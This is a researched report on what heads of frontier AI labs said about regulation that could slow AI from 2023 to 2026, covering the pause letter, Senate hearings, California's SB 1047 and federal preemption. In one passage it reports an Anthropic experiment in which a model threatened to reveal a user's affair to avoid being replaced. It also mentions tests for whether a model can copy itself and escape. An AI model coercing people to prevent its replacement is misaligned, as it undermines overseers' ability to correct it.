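# What the heads of frontier AI labs have said about regulation that could slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

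## Ways regulation can slow AI, and the calls for licensing in 2023

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies can afford to train them. Five that do, often called frontier labs, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Since 2023 their leaders have publicly argued over whether the law should slow the labs down, and have both asked for binding rules and fought them.

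Sam Altman heads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes Claude. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and Elon Musk runs xAI. Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 and led it until August 2026. He then became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026).

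A leader's committee testimony, a lab's formal letters and its lobbying are all evidence of the lab's position, but they are not always consistent.

### How each kind of rule could delay a model

A transparency law requires developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents. Complying takes staff time, but the law gives the state no power to stop a model. It could cause delay only indirectly, for example if a company held a model back to avoid publishing the test results.

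Liability can slow AI because a firm that fears having to pay for harm has a reason to test for longer, though the firm itself decides how long. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, favoured this approach in May 2023, when he proposed a federal right for people to sue over harm from AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, replied that litigation can take a decade or more.

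Mandatory testing adds a step before release. How much it slows a company depends on what happens after a bad result. If the developer only has to publish the score, the rule is close to a transparency law, but if the model has to pass, someone has the power to block its release.

Licensing gives the government an explicit veto, because a company needs a permit to build or release models above a set threshold, and the government can withdraw that permit. Lawmakers can base the threshold on a model's capabilities or on the amount of computation used to train it, known as a compute threshold. Under licensing, the company must wait until it has a permit. Under a blocking power, it may go ahead unless the government uses its legal authority to stop a particular model that it judges too dangerous. Either power causes more delay if it applies before training than if it applies only before release,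 because a lab can use a trained model internally without releasing it.

A pause is the least targeted of these measures because it temporarily stops the training or development of more capable models, whether or not any of them has failed a test.

The word "moratorium" has two meanings in this debate. In 2023, campaigners for a pause used it for a government order to stop AI training. In 2025, it became the usual name for a proposal in Congress to bar US states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which would have halted state regulation rather than AI development.

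### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most advanced model, in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that covered "all key actors", and wanted governments to impose it if the labs would not act quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Other AI research could continue.

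Musk was the only one of the five lab leaders to sign, and Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, counted him among the best-known names. He was also starting a lab. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*, a Nevada filing dated 9 March shows that he had registered X.AI with himself as sole director. A stop at the level of GPT-4 would not have set back a company with no model, and would have given it time to catch up. Musk had been warning about AI for years, however, so this does not prove that he signed to help his company.

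Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all declined, and Pichai would not commit Google to a pause either (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). Amodei has since said that a pause made little sense in 2023.

Hassabis later gave his reasons. He said only the signatories would have stopped, while a useful pause would need the whole world, including China, and nobody could monitor it. He also thought a pause could backfire. Chips and data centres would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium, so by the end far more people could train a dangerous model, and many unknown actors would have replaced the few leading labs that knew one another. This last argument is good against a ten-year pause but weak against a six-month one. On his first two points, the letter had set the right conditions, that everyone take part and that the pause be verified, but it offered no way to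 meet them.

At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April, Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023), and added that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4. The letter had based its case partly on an OpenAI statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used. The letter said "That point is now", so Altman and the signatories disagreed largely about timing.

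Altman gave a fuller answer a month later, when Hawley asked him in the Senate whether he would pause for six months. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) prints his reply as part of Hawley's question, but the speaker is plainly Altman, since he talks about what "we" did after training GPT-4. He said OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, but he still thought the letter had the wrong frame. He cared more about audits, safety standards that a model must pass before training, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. After a six-month pause, he said, nobody would know what to do next. He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and would need to stop, but he saw no reason to stop yet.

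By Altman's own account, the pause would have had little effect on OpenAI in those six months, but he rejected the principle of stopping for a fixed period.

Nobody else at the hearing defended a pause. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat chairing it, warned that the rest of the world would not wait. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed out that no institution existed to enforce a pause. Even Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and would rather hold back a system from very large numbers of people until there was a good case that it was safe.

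### What Altman asked the Senate for

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the hearing on 16 May 2023. People usually cite it when they say Altman asked Congress to license AI. He did, but the written proposal he submitted was much weaker than the one people remember.

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) made three suggestions. First, the government "should consider" combining "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold of capabilities with incentives to comply, so that companies would test their models internally and externally before release and publish the results. Second, safety standards should be written and updated through a process open to many kinds of experts. Third, policymakers should consider how to apply licensing worldwide, including through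 some form of intergovernmental oversight.

Either a register or a licensing requirement would have met the written text's terms. Officials can use a register to see which models exist, but they need a licensing requirement to refuse one. The text proposes no new agency and no power to withdraw a licence, and it makes no comparison with nuclear regulation.

Those proposals came out under questioning, mostly in response to other people. In his spoken opening, Altman left out registration and said the government "might consider" licensing and testing. Marcus then told Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, that the country probably needed a cabinet-level body for AI, and repeated his earlier suggestion of an international one. Altman backed him and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, as a precedent. He conceded that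 the idea sounded naive but thought it workable, because few firms could supply competitive chips and the United States had power over them, which would let it set standards that other countries had to work with.

Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, proposed the agency and its power to revoke licences, comparing AI with nuclear plants, which nobody may build without a permit. Asked whether AI tools should need a licence, Altman said "we've been calling for this", and he was "enthusiastic" about an agency. He also said the agency should clearly have the power Graham proposed to put a company out of business by taking away its licence.

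By the time Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three concrete rules, Altman had made the whole package his own. He would:

- set up an agency to license every project whose models pass a given level of capability, with the power to withdraw the licence
- write safety standards around dangerous capabilities, with specific tests a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers
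- require audits by independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency.

This is full licensing, and it would have let officials hold up OpenAI's models indefinitely. Not everyone in the industry agreed. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the other corporate witness, wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, and told Graham she did not think a new agency was needed. Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them".

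Licensing might have done little to slow AI development in 2023. Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, asked what sort of scheme could cope with such a broad technology. Altman replied that licensing was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks, and not for what models could do at the time. He was unsure how far off artificial general intelligence was.

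Altman's answer to Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat who wanted a legal definition of which models would need a licence, does not fit easily with this. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest to write, although it would have to change as training methods became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capability, such as whether a model could help create novel biological agents, or could persuade or manipulate people and change their beliefs. Yet earlier in the same hearing he had told Hawley that existing models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns. Read literally, his second test might already have required a licence for GPT-4. Congress passed no licensing law that year, so the difficulty was never resolved, and by the time Altman testified again in 2025 he had turned against requiring government approval before release.

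### The extinction statement and Amodei's testimony

Two weeks after the hearing, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had declined to sign the pause letter, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence declares that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Executives from Google and Microsoft also signed, but none from Meta did, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement posted the day the statement was released.

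Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) compared the new statement with the earlier pause letter. Altman had criticized the pause letter for lacking nuance, then signed a 22-word statement that had even less but did not call for a pause. Its signatories endorsed a view about AI's dangers without committing to any rule. Hassabis has said that he signed to put credible people on record against the idea that there was no risk, and that he would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits. The statement is almost worthless as evidence of what the labs would accept from a regulator, but signatories who later oppose regulation would find it harder to argue that the risks are imaginary.

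Amodei testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July. The other witnesses were the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). His warning was more specific than Altman's: AI could make it easier for malicious actors to produce biological weapons. He proposed securing the AI supply chain and testing the most powerful models, with government funding for the testing, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023). The proposals overlapped with Altman's, but Amodei emphasised the tests, whereas Altman had emphasised licences and the agency that would grant them. Testing constrains a lab only to the extent that failing a test has consequences.

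### Would licensing have protected the companies that asked for it?

Regulatory capture is the term for rules that end up serving the firms they regulate. Applied to licensing, the argument has four steps:

1. Much of the cost of getting a licence is fixed. The evaluations, auditors and lawyers cost about the same whatever the size of the applicant.
2. A large firm can spread that cost over far more revenue.
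3. Licensing therefore discourages small firms from building models that large firms go on building.
4. So the large firms face less competition than before, and may come out ahead even after paying their own bills.

When Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked about the perils of an agency, Marcus said the burden could be so heavy "that only the big players can do it", with little gain in safety.

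Altman had raised the same danger moments earlier, along with the risk that regulation would slow American industry until China moved ahead. He offered the threshold in response. "The regulatory pressure should be on us," he said, and on Google and the few others in the lead. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use, but not a full exemption, because a smaller model could still do great harm.

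This reply accepts the first two steps and refutes the third, at least for a firm well below the compute threshold. It is weaker for a firm that wants to catch up with OpenAI, because that firm has to cross the threshold to compete. But Altman told Booker that few companies would ever train true frontier models, because of the resources required. If so, the cost of training already keeps most rivals out, and a licence adds little to that barrier. The reply also depends on where the threshold stays. As training grows more efficient, a fixed threshold exempts more capable models, and lowering it to cover them brings in the smaller developers Altman had promised to spare.

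Hawley raised a different worry, that agencies usually come under the control of the industries they oversee, and no threshold would address that. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, thought the weak point was expertise. He told the witnesses that if a new agency didn't have enough scientists of its own, "you guys will run circles around 'em".

Europe was a harder test of Altman's reply because it already had a bill under consideration. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time*, citing documents the magazine had obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied officials in 2022 over the EU's AI Act. The company wanted to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the Act's high-risk category, which carried duties on transparency and human oversight. It argued that the risk lay in particular uses of a model, not the model itself, which is roughly the position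 IBM took in Washington while Altman was arguing for licences. About a week after his Senate appearance, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the draft. Within days he said it had no plans to leave.

OpenAI was seeking relief for its own products, so the small-developer exemption does not justify its position. Altman could fairly say that GPT-3 was far below any threshold he had in mind. Even so, his company resisted pressure from a nearly finished law, while he welcomed pressure from a licensing scheme that nobody had drafted. At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal had described this pattern in industries that favour rules "but not those rules", though he thought these witnesses were different.

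The lobbying is also some evidence against the simplest version of the capture argument, in which OpenAI wanted heavy compliance costs as a barrier against smaller rivals. OpenAI could have supported such costs in Brussels, but it tried to get them reduced.

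## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over open weights, 2024

Congress never wrote the licensing law that Altman had described, and the next serious attempt to regulate frontier models came from a state. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, which gave the labs a specific text to support or oppose. The California Senate gave the bill final approval that August by 29 votes to 9, according to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

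### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would reset the operation thresholds every year. The dollar thresholds would change only with inflation, so a start-up that spent less than $100 million training its own model would stay exempt however capable the model was.

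The duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have to explain how the developer planned to test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, but the developer could choose the details. After training, the developer would have to assess the model and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. An independent auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

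The attorney general could sue violators. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, so about $10 million for a model just over the threshold. For later violations it was 30%.

Wiener accepted large amendments in August. The main changes from the California Legislature's version of 3 July were these:

| | Version of 3 July | Final version |
|---|---|---|
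| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency |
| Fines | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Compliance filings | Under penalty of perjury | No new criminal penalty |
| Tests | Developer names specific tests before training | Developer records specific tests before use or release |
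| Safety protocol | Developer sends it to the new division | Developer publishes a redacted copy |
| Audits | From 2028 | From 2026, under binding state rules |
| Shutdown | Applies to "a covered model" | Applies only to copies the developer controls |

Most of these changes made the bill less strict, though audits would start two years earlier. The July version would have let a court issue an injunction only if a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, and it listed shutdown and deletion among the possible orders. The final version removed both the list and the condition, which makes the change to injunctions harder to classify. Calvin, writing for a group that backed the bill, argued in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that existing California law already set a high bar for injunctions, because a judge must find a threat of irreparable injury.

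### Which duties could have delayed a model

The provision most likely to delay a model banned developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The July version of the bill had banned only commercial or public use. The final version also barred a lab from using such a model privately for its own research.

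But the developer would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable, and would have needed nobody's approval to release a model. To stop a release, the attorney general would have had to persuade a court. The bill would therefore have given the state much less power than a licensing system or the authority to block releases itself.

The pre-training duties could have delayed a training run while a company wrote its protocol and built its shutdown controls. The delay would probably have been short for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already had similar voluntary protocols. The incident reports and whistleblower protections could not have delayed a release, and neither could the signed statement of compliance, which a developer could have filed up to 30 days afterwards. The audits could have embarrassed a company, but it would not have had to follow the auditor's recommendations.

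### How the labs responded

In June, Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote to Wiener that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill called for, and that the bill put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Wiener answered that the bill neither covered start-ups nor banned open-source releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman's objection about the tests had some merit, because they were immature in 2024. Google warned in a letter that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, as quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

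Anthropic tried to change the bill. In a "support if amended" letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wanted to remove:

- most enforcement before harm occurs, including fines for a protocol that the state considered inadequate
- the Frontier Model Division
- a duty on cloud companies to identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model
- uniform public pricing for models and computing
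- the references to perjury.

Anthropic wanted companies to publish a safety protocol and be truthful about it, without the state dictating its contents. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, and that a state agency with no experience building frontier models might order the wrong precautions. Anthropic's own protocol had taken months to draft, and the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities.

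Supporters of a tougher bill thought this would remove the part that mattered. Liability after the event can only compensate the victims of the first catastrophe, and a company may not have enough money to do even that. The threat of a lawsuit therefore adds little deterrence once the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. KQED reported that Wiener said he would not accept amendments that made the bill weak.

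Wiener still accepted many of Anthropic's proposed amendments. On 21 August, Anthropic sent a second letter, this time to Governor Gavin Newsom and signed by Amodei (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei described the new bill as halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed, and wrote that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", although he was not certain. He still objected to the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm, the 72-hour deadline and the customer checks. He did not explicitly ask Newsom to sign the bill, but he expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

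OpenAI's letter, dated the same day, reached the opposite conclusion. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier models because biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security and federal agencies have the expertise (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would also make it harder for American companies to compete with China, and warned that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California. He wrote that states could address narrower problems, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

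Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, since Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the safety protocols but not to the protocols themselves. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener also called the threat of companies leaving a "tired argument", because the bill applied to any company serving Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. That answers the threat to relocate, but not another warning in Kwon's letter, taken from Representative Zoe Lofgren, that companies might not release some models in California.

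Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, were harsher. In an open letter, they wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. They too doubted that Congress would act, and pointed out that a later federal law could override California's. OpenAI said they had misrepresented its position.

Musk was the only one of the five lab leaders to back the bill outright. He posted on X in late August that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill. It would also have applied to xAI once the company trained a large enough model.

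### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected above all to regulating models by size. A law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", he wrote, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where a system was used, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

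These two complaints conflict. If small models are equally dangerous, the remedy is a broader law, which would burden more companies. California Compute, a website that answers objections to the bill, similarly argued that no law can anticipate every risk, so the state could have started with the largest models and widened the rules later. Newsom preferred to regulate uses, but such a rule restrains only people who obey it, and the bill was largely about people and models that would not obey it.

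Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, so he did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower transparency law that Anthropic (2025) had endorsed.

### Did OpenAI contradict Altman?

Saunders and Kokotajlo's charge depends on how close SB 1047 was to what Altman had asked the Senate for in 2023.

SB 1047 was a state bill, whereas Altman had wanted a federal agency, with international standards to follow, and had not asked for state laws. A company can consistently want one national regulator while opposing fifty state ones. This is OpenAI's best argument, and a fair one, because a frontier model is available in every state at once and California has no intelligence agencies to advise it on bioweapons.

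OpenAI had little reason to object to the threshold. Altman had preferred to define covered models by capability but had said a compute threshold would be easier to write. He had also wanted regulatory pressure to fall on the leading companies, and the $100 million floor did that. President Biden's executive order on AI, which Kwon praised in his letter, used the same figure of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers had to report to the federal government.

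SB 1047's enforcement provisions were far milder than those Altman had endorsed in 2023, which were full licensing, compulsory tests and independent audits. The bill required no permits and let developers design their own tests. Only the independent audits remained close to what he had endorsed.

The case that OpenAI reversed its position therefore rests on Kwon's second argument, about innovation. If a law without permits would slow the industry and drive engineers away, as he argued, a licensing agency would slow it more, whether it was state or federal. The federal bills Kwon listed as alternatives also seem weaker than what Altman proposed in his testimony. They would have given the federal AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, widened researchers' access to computing, and paid for AI education, but none would have required licenses for AI models. OpenAI could also have supported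 SB 1047 while still seeking federal rules, since the bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

So opposing a state bill did not contradict Altman's testimony, but the letter's warning about innovation did. Kwon signed the letter, and a company letter is weaker evidence of Altman's own view than his testimony is. Still, the letter is consistent with Altman's change of position by 2025.

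### Why open weights were a special case

Meta had a reason to object that did not apply to OpenAI. It published the weights, or trained parameters, of its Llama models, so anyone could download, run and alter the models. Zuckerberg calls this open source, although Llama's licence has restrictions.

Mark Zuckerberg made his case for open models in an open letter of 23 July 2024, released with Llama 3.1. He wrote that developers want models they can adapt, run on their own machines and keep using if a supplier changes its terms. Meta could offer such models, he said, because selling access to models was not its business, as it was for its rivals. On safety, he argued that many outsiders can inspect an open model, and that large institutions can use their greater computing power to hold off bad actors who have the same models. He thought that keeping weights secret would not stop China, whose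 spies could steal them, and would deprive American start-ups and universities of the models.

SB 1047 was harder on developers who released open weights, because a company can shut down a model on its own servers but not a copy on somebody else's computer. The July text did not clearly excuse developers from having to shut down such copies. The August amendment did, but it made no other provision for shutting those copies down.

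The harder problem was the bill's requirement that developers assess the risk from altered copies of a model before releasing it. A closed lab can watch for misuse, block accounts and repair a faulty safeguard, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away without the developer knowing. Meta would have had to show that Llama was reasonably safe even if people tried to make it dangerous. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported critics' fear that Meta would stop publishing weights instead, which would hurt start-ups that cannot afford to train their own models. Mozilla (2024) wanted the law to divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to what each can do to cause or prevent harm.

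The amendments helped here too. A developer would answer only for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled", where the July text had said "enabled". But the amendments were stricter about public information. The July text had excused harm from any information publicly accessible elsewhere, while the final text excused it only if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information. The final definition of a covered copy is also oddly drafted. Read literally, it leaves out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which is nearly all fine-tuned copies.

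The burden on Meta was real, but it followed from a difference in risk, because nobody can recall published weights. If a closed lab discovers after release that its model can help make a pathogen, it can withdraw the model that day, whereas an open developer has to find the problem before release. Zuckerberg's reply about well-resourced defenders is plausible for spam or hacking, where defenders can run the same models at greater scale. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and more computing power does not by itself protect people from a pathogen.

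The dispute was also partly hypothetical in July 2024, because Meta had trained the largest Llama 3.1 model with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half of the bill's threshold.

### Meta's position since 2024

Zuckerberg said in a podcast interview in April 2024 that Meta would withhold a model if its capabilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. On 30 July 2025, he wrote in a public note on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. He gave investors a commercial reason the same day, wondering whether sharing very large models mainly helped competitors.

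Meta was no friendlier to regulation despite his new caution. Earlier that month the European Commission had published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that Meta would not sign. He wrote that the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would throttle frontier AI in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still had to comply with the Act, but it could choose its own way of doing so.

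The Act was also more likely to cover Meta's models than SB 1047 had been. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, and the largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds that. The Act's exemptions for open models do not apply above its threshold.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models, without publishing the weights. It offered the model in its own apps and to selected partners, and said it hoped to open later versions. Meta can switch off a model it keeps on its own servers, so Sherman's complaint about impossible obligations on open-source providers does not apply to Muse Spark. In September 2026 Zuckerberg nonetheless refused to join the calls for a slowdown.

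## The fight over state AI laws and the turn to binding rules, 2025 to mid-2026

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, many other states tried to pass their own AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to help stop them.

### OpenAI's offer to the White House

On 13 March, OpenAI (2025) responded to the White House science office's call for ideas for an "AI Action Plan". It counted 781 AI-related bills that states had already introduced that year. OpenAI proposed that AI companies could volunteer to work with the Commerce Department, which would set up testing, coordinate technical standards and share classified intelligence about threats. In return, participating companies would get liability protection, including preemption (federal law overriding state law) of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example of such a rule.

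Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said part of the incentive to join should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). In its 2024 letter against SB 1047, OpenAI had argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead of the states. The new plan kept the objection to state regulation but dropped the federal regulation, so a lab that joined would be exempt from state safety rules without taking on binding federal ones.

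OpenAI's main reason was competition with China. It argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and so put American companies at a disadvantage. But the same is true of federal laws, so this is an argument against regulating AI at all. It doesn't show that the federal government should regulate AI instead of the states.

In its submission, Google also asked the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", according to TechTarget.

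### Altman's second Senate hearing

Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". People mostly remember the hearing for his use of the word "disastrous", but they often misreport what he applied it to. According to the introduction to Lima-Strong's transcript for Tech Policy Press (2025), Altman rejected proposals that developers vet their systems before release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that summary in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* and asked whether OpenAI planned to stop vetting its models.

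Altman was actually answering a narrower question. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, had asked how harmful it would be for America to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." So he was rejecting prior government approval, not testing. He later told Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process, though Hickenlooper had asked only about voluntary evaluations.

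This was still a reversal for Altman, who two years earlier had been enthusiastic about an agency that could refuse or withdraw a licence. Cruz's wording was loaded, but Altman didn't distinguish between a heavy-handed approval process and a light one. He complained that OpenAI's new models arrive late in Europe because of a "long process before a model can go out", an objection that would apply to almost any approval requirement.

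Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not and that "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid of it going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works". He didn't explain the change further. He then compared AI to flying, where passengers want to trust the plane without testing it themselves. They can do so partly because regulators approve aircraft before they enter service.

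Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, reported that half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the summer of 2024, and that nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales by the time of the hearing. These changes since 2023 are consistent with a commercial explanation for the reversal, but they do not prove it.

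Altman was clearer about state laws. He told Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, that complying with 50 sets of rules would be "quite bad" and that he wanted one light federal framework. Cruz asked the witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that a single light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me".

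### The ten-year moratorium

Within days House Republicans added the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill, with no federal rules to replace the state ones. The measure was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

Amodei attacked the moratorium in the *New York Times* on 5 June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument", as quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. He wrote that AI might change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". He also described an experiment in which Anthropic's latest model threatened to expose a user's affair after being told that a newer model would replace it. He argued that if Congress stopped the states from acting without a federal plan, nobody would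 be able to respond to such risks.

He wanted a federal transparency standard instead of the moratorium. Developers would have to adopt policies for testing their models, publish those policies along with their plans for reducing risk, and disclose what they had done in response to the test results. But he conceded that the fear of inconsistent state laws was understandable, thought that state laws should also be limited to transparency, and accepted that a national standard could supersede them.

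Amodei and Altman therefore both accepted preemption. They disagreed about whether Congress had to pass a safety rule in exchange, and the rule Amodei had in mind would not have delayed anyone's models by much. In a statement that October, Amodei repeated that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal approach and had objected to the moratorium because it offered no federal alternative.

*This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that Amodei's proposal was self-interested because it would reduce the competition Anthropic faced. Anthropic already published most of what he wanted to make compulsory, so the rule would have cost it less than it cost some rivals. But writing up tests costs little compared with training a frontier model, and a transparency standard would not let anyone keep a competitor's model off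 the market.

In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the measure to satisfy budget rules, so that states would have to observe the moratorium to remain eligible for extra federal broadband money. He then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, as Inside Privacy recounted. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove his own provision and only Senator Thom Tillis voted to keep it. Still, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium.

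Supporters of preemption tried again in December with the annual defence bill. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, admitted that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The final version left the provision out, and Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) counted this as the White House's second major defeat of the year on the issue.

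Trump then issued an executive order calling for a minimally burdensome national framework, as Jung (2026) described in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. An order cannot override state laws by itself; OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its submission that this would take an act of Congress. The order instead directed federal agencies to challenge state laws and threatened to withhold federal money. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that the White House also directly lobbied Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah.

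In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that included preemption of state AI laws and asked Congress to enact it by the end of the year, according to Proskauer (2026). On 4 June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

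In 2025, though, Congress considered ten years of preemption with nothing in return. The 2026 draft offered three years along with a federal framework, and in July House members introduced a separate bill, based on the draft, that proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In mid-September Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills introduced in the two chambers.

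### SB 53, a law that slows almost nothing

California had meanwhile passed SB 53, the sort of law Amodei said states should pass. Wiener wrote it as a successor to his vetoed bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

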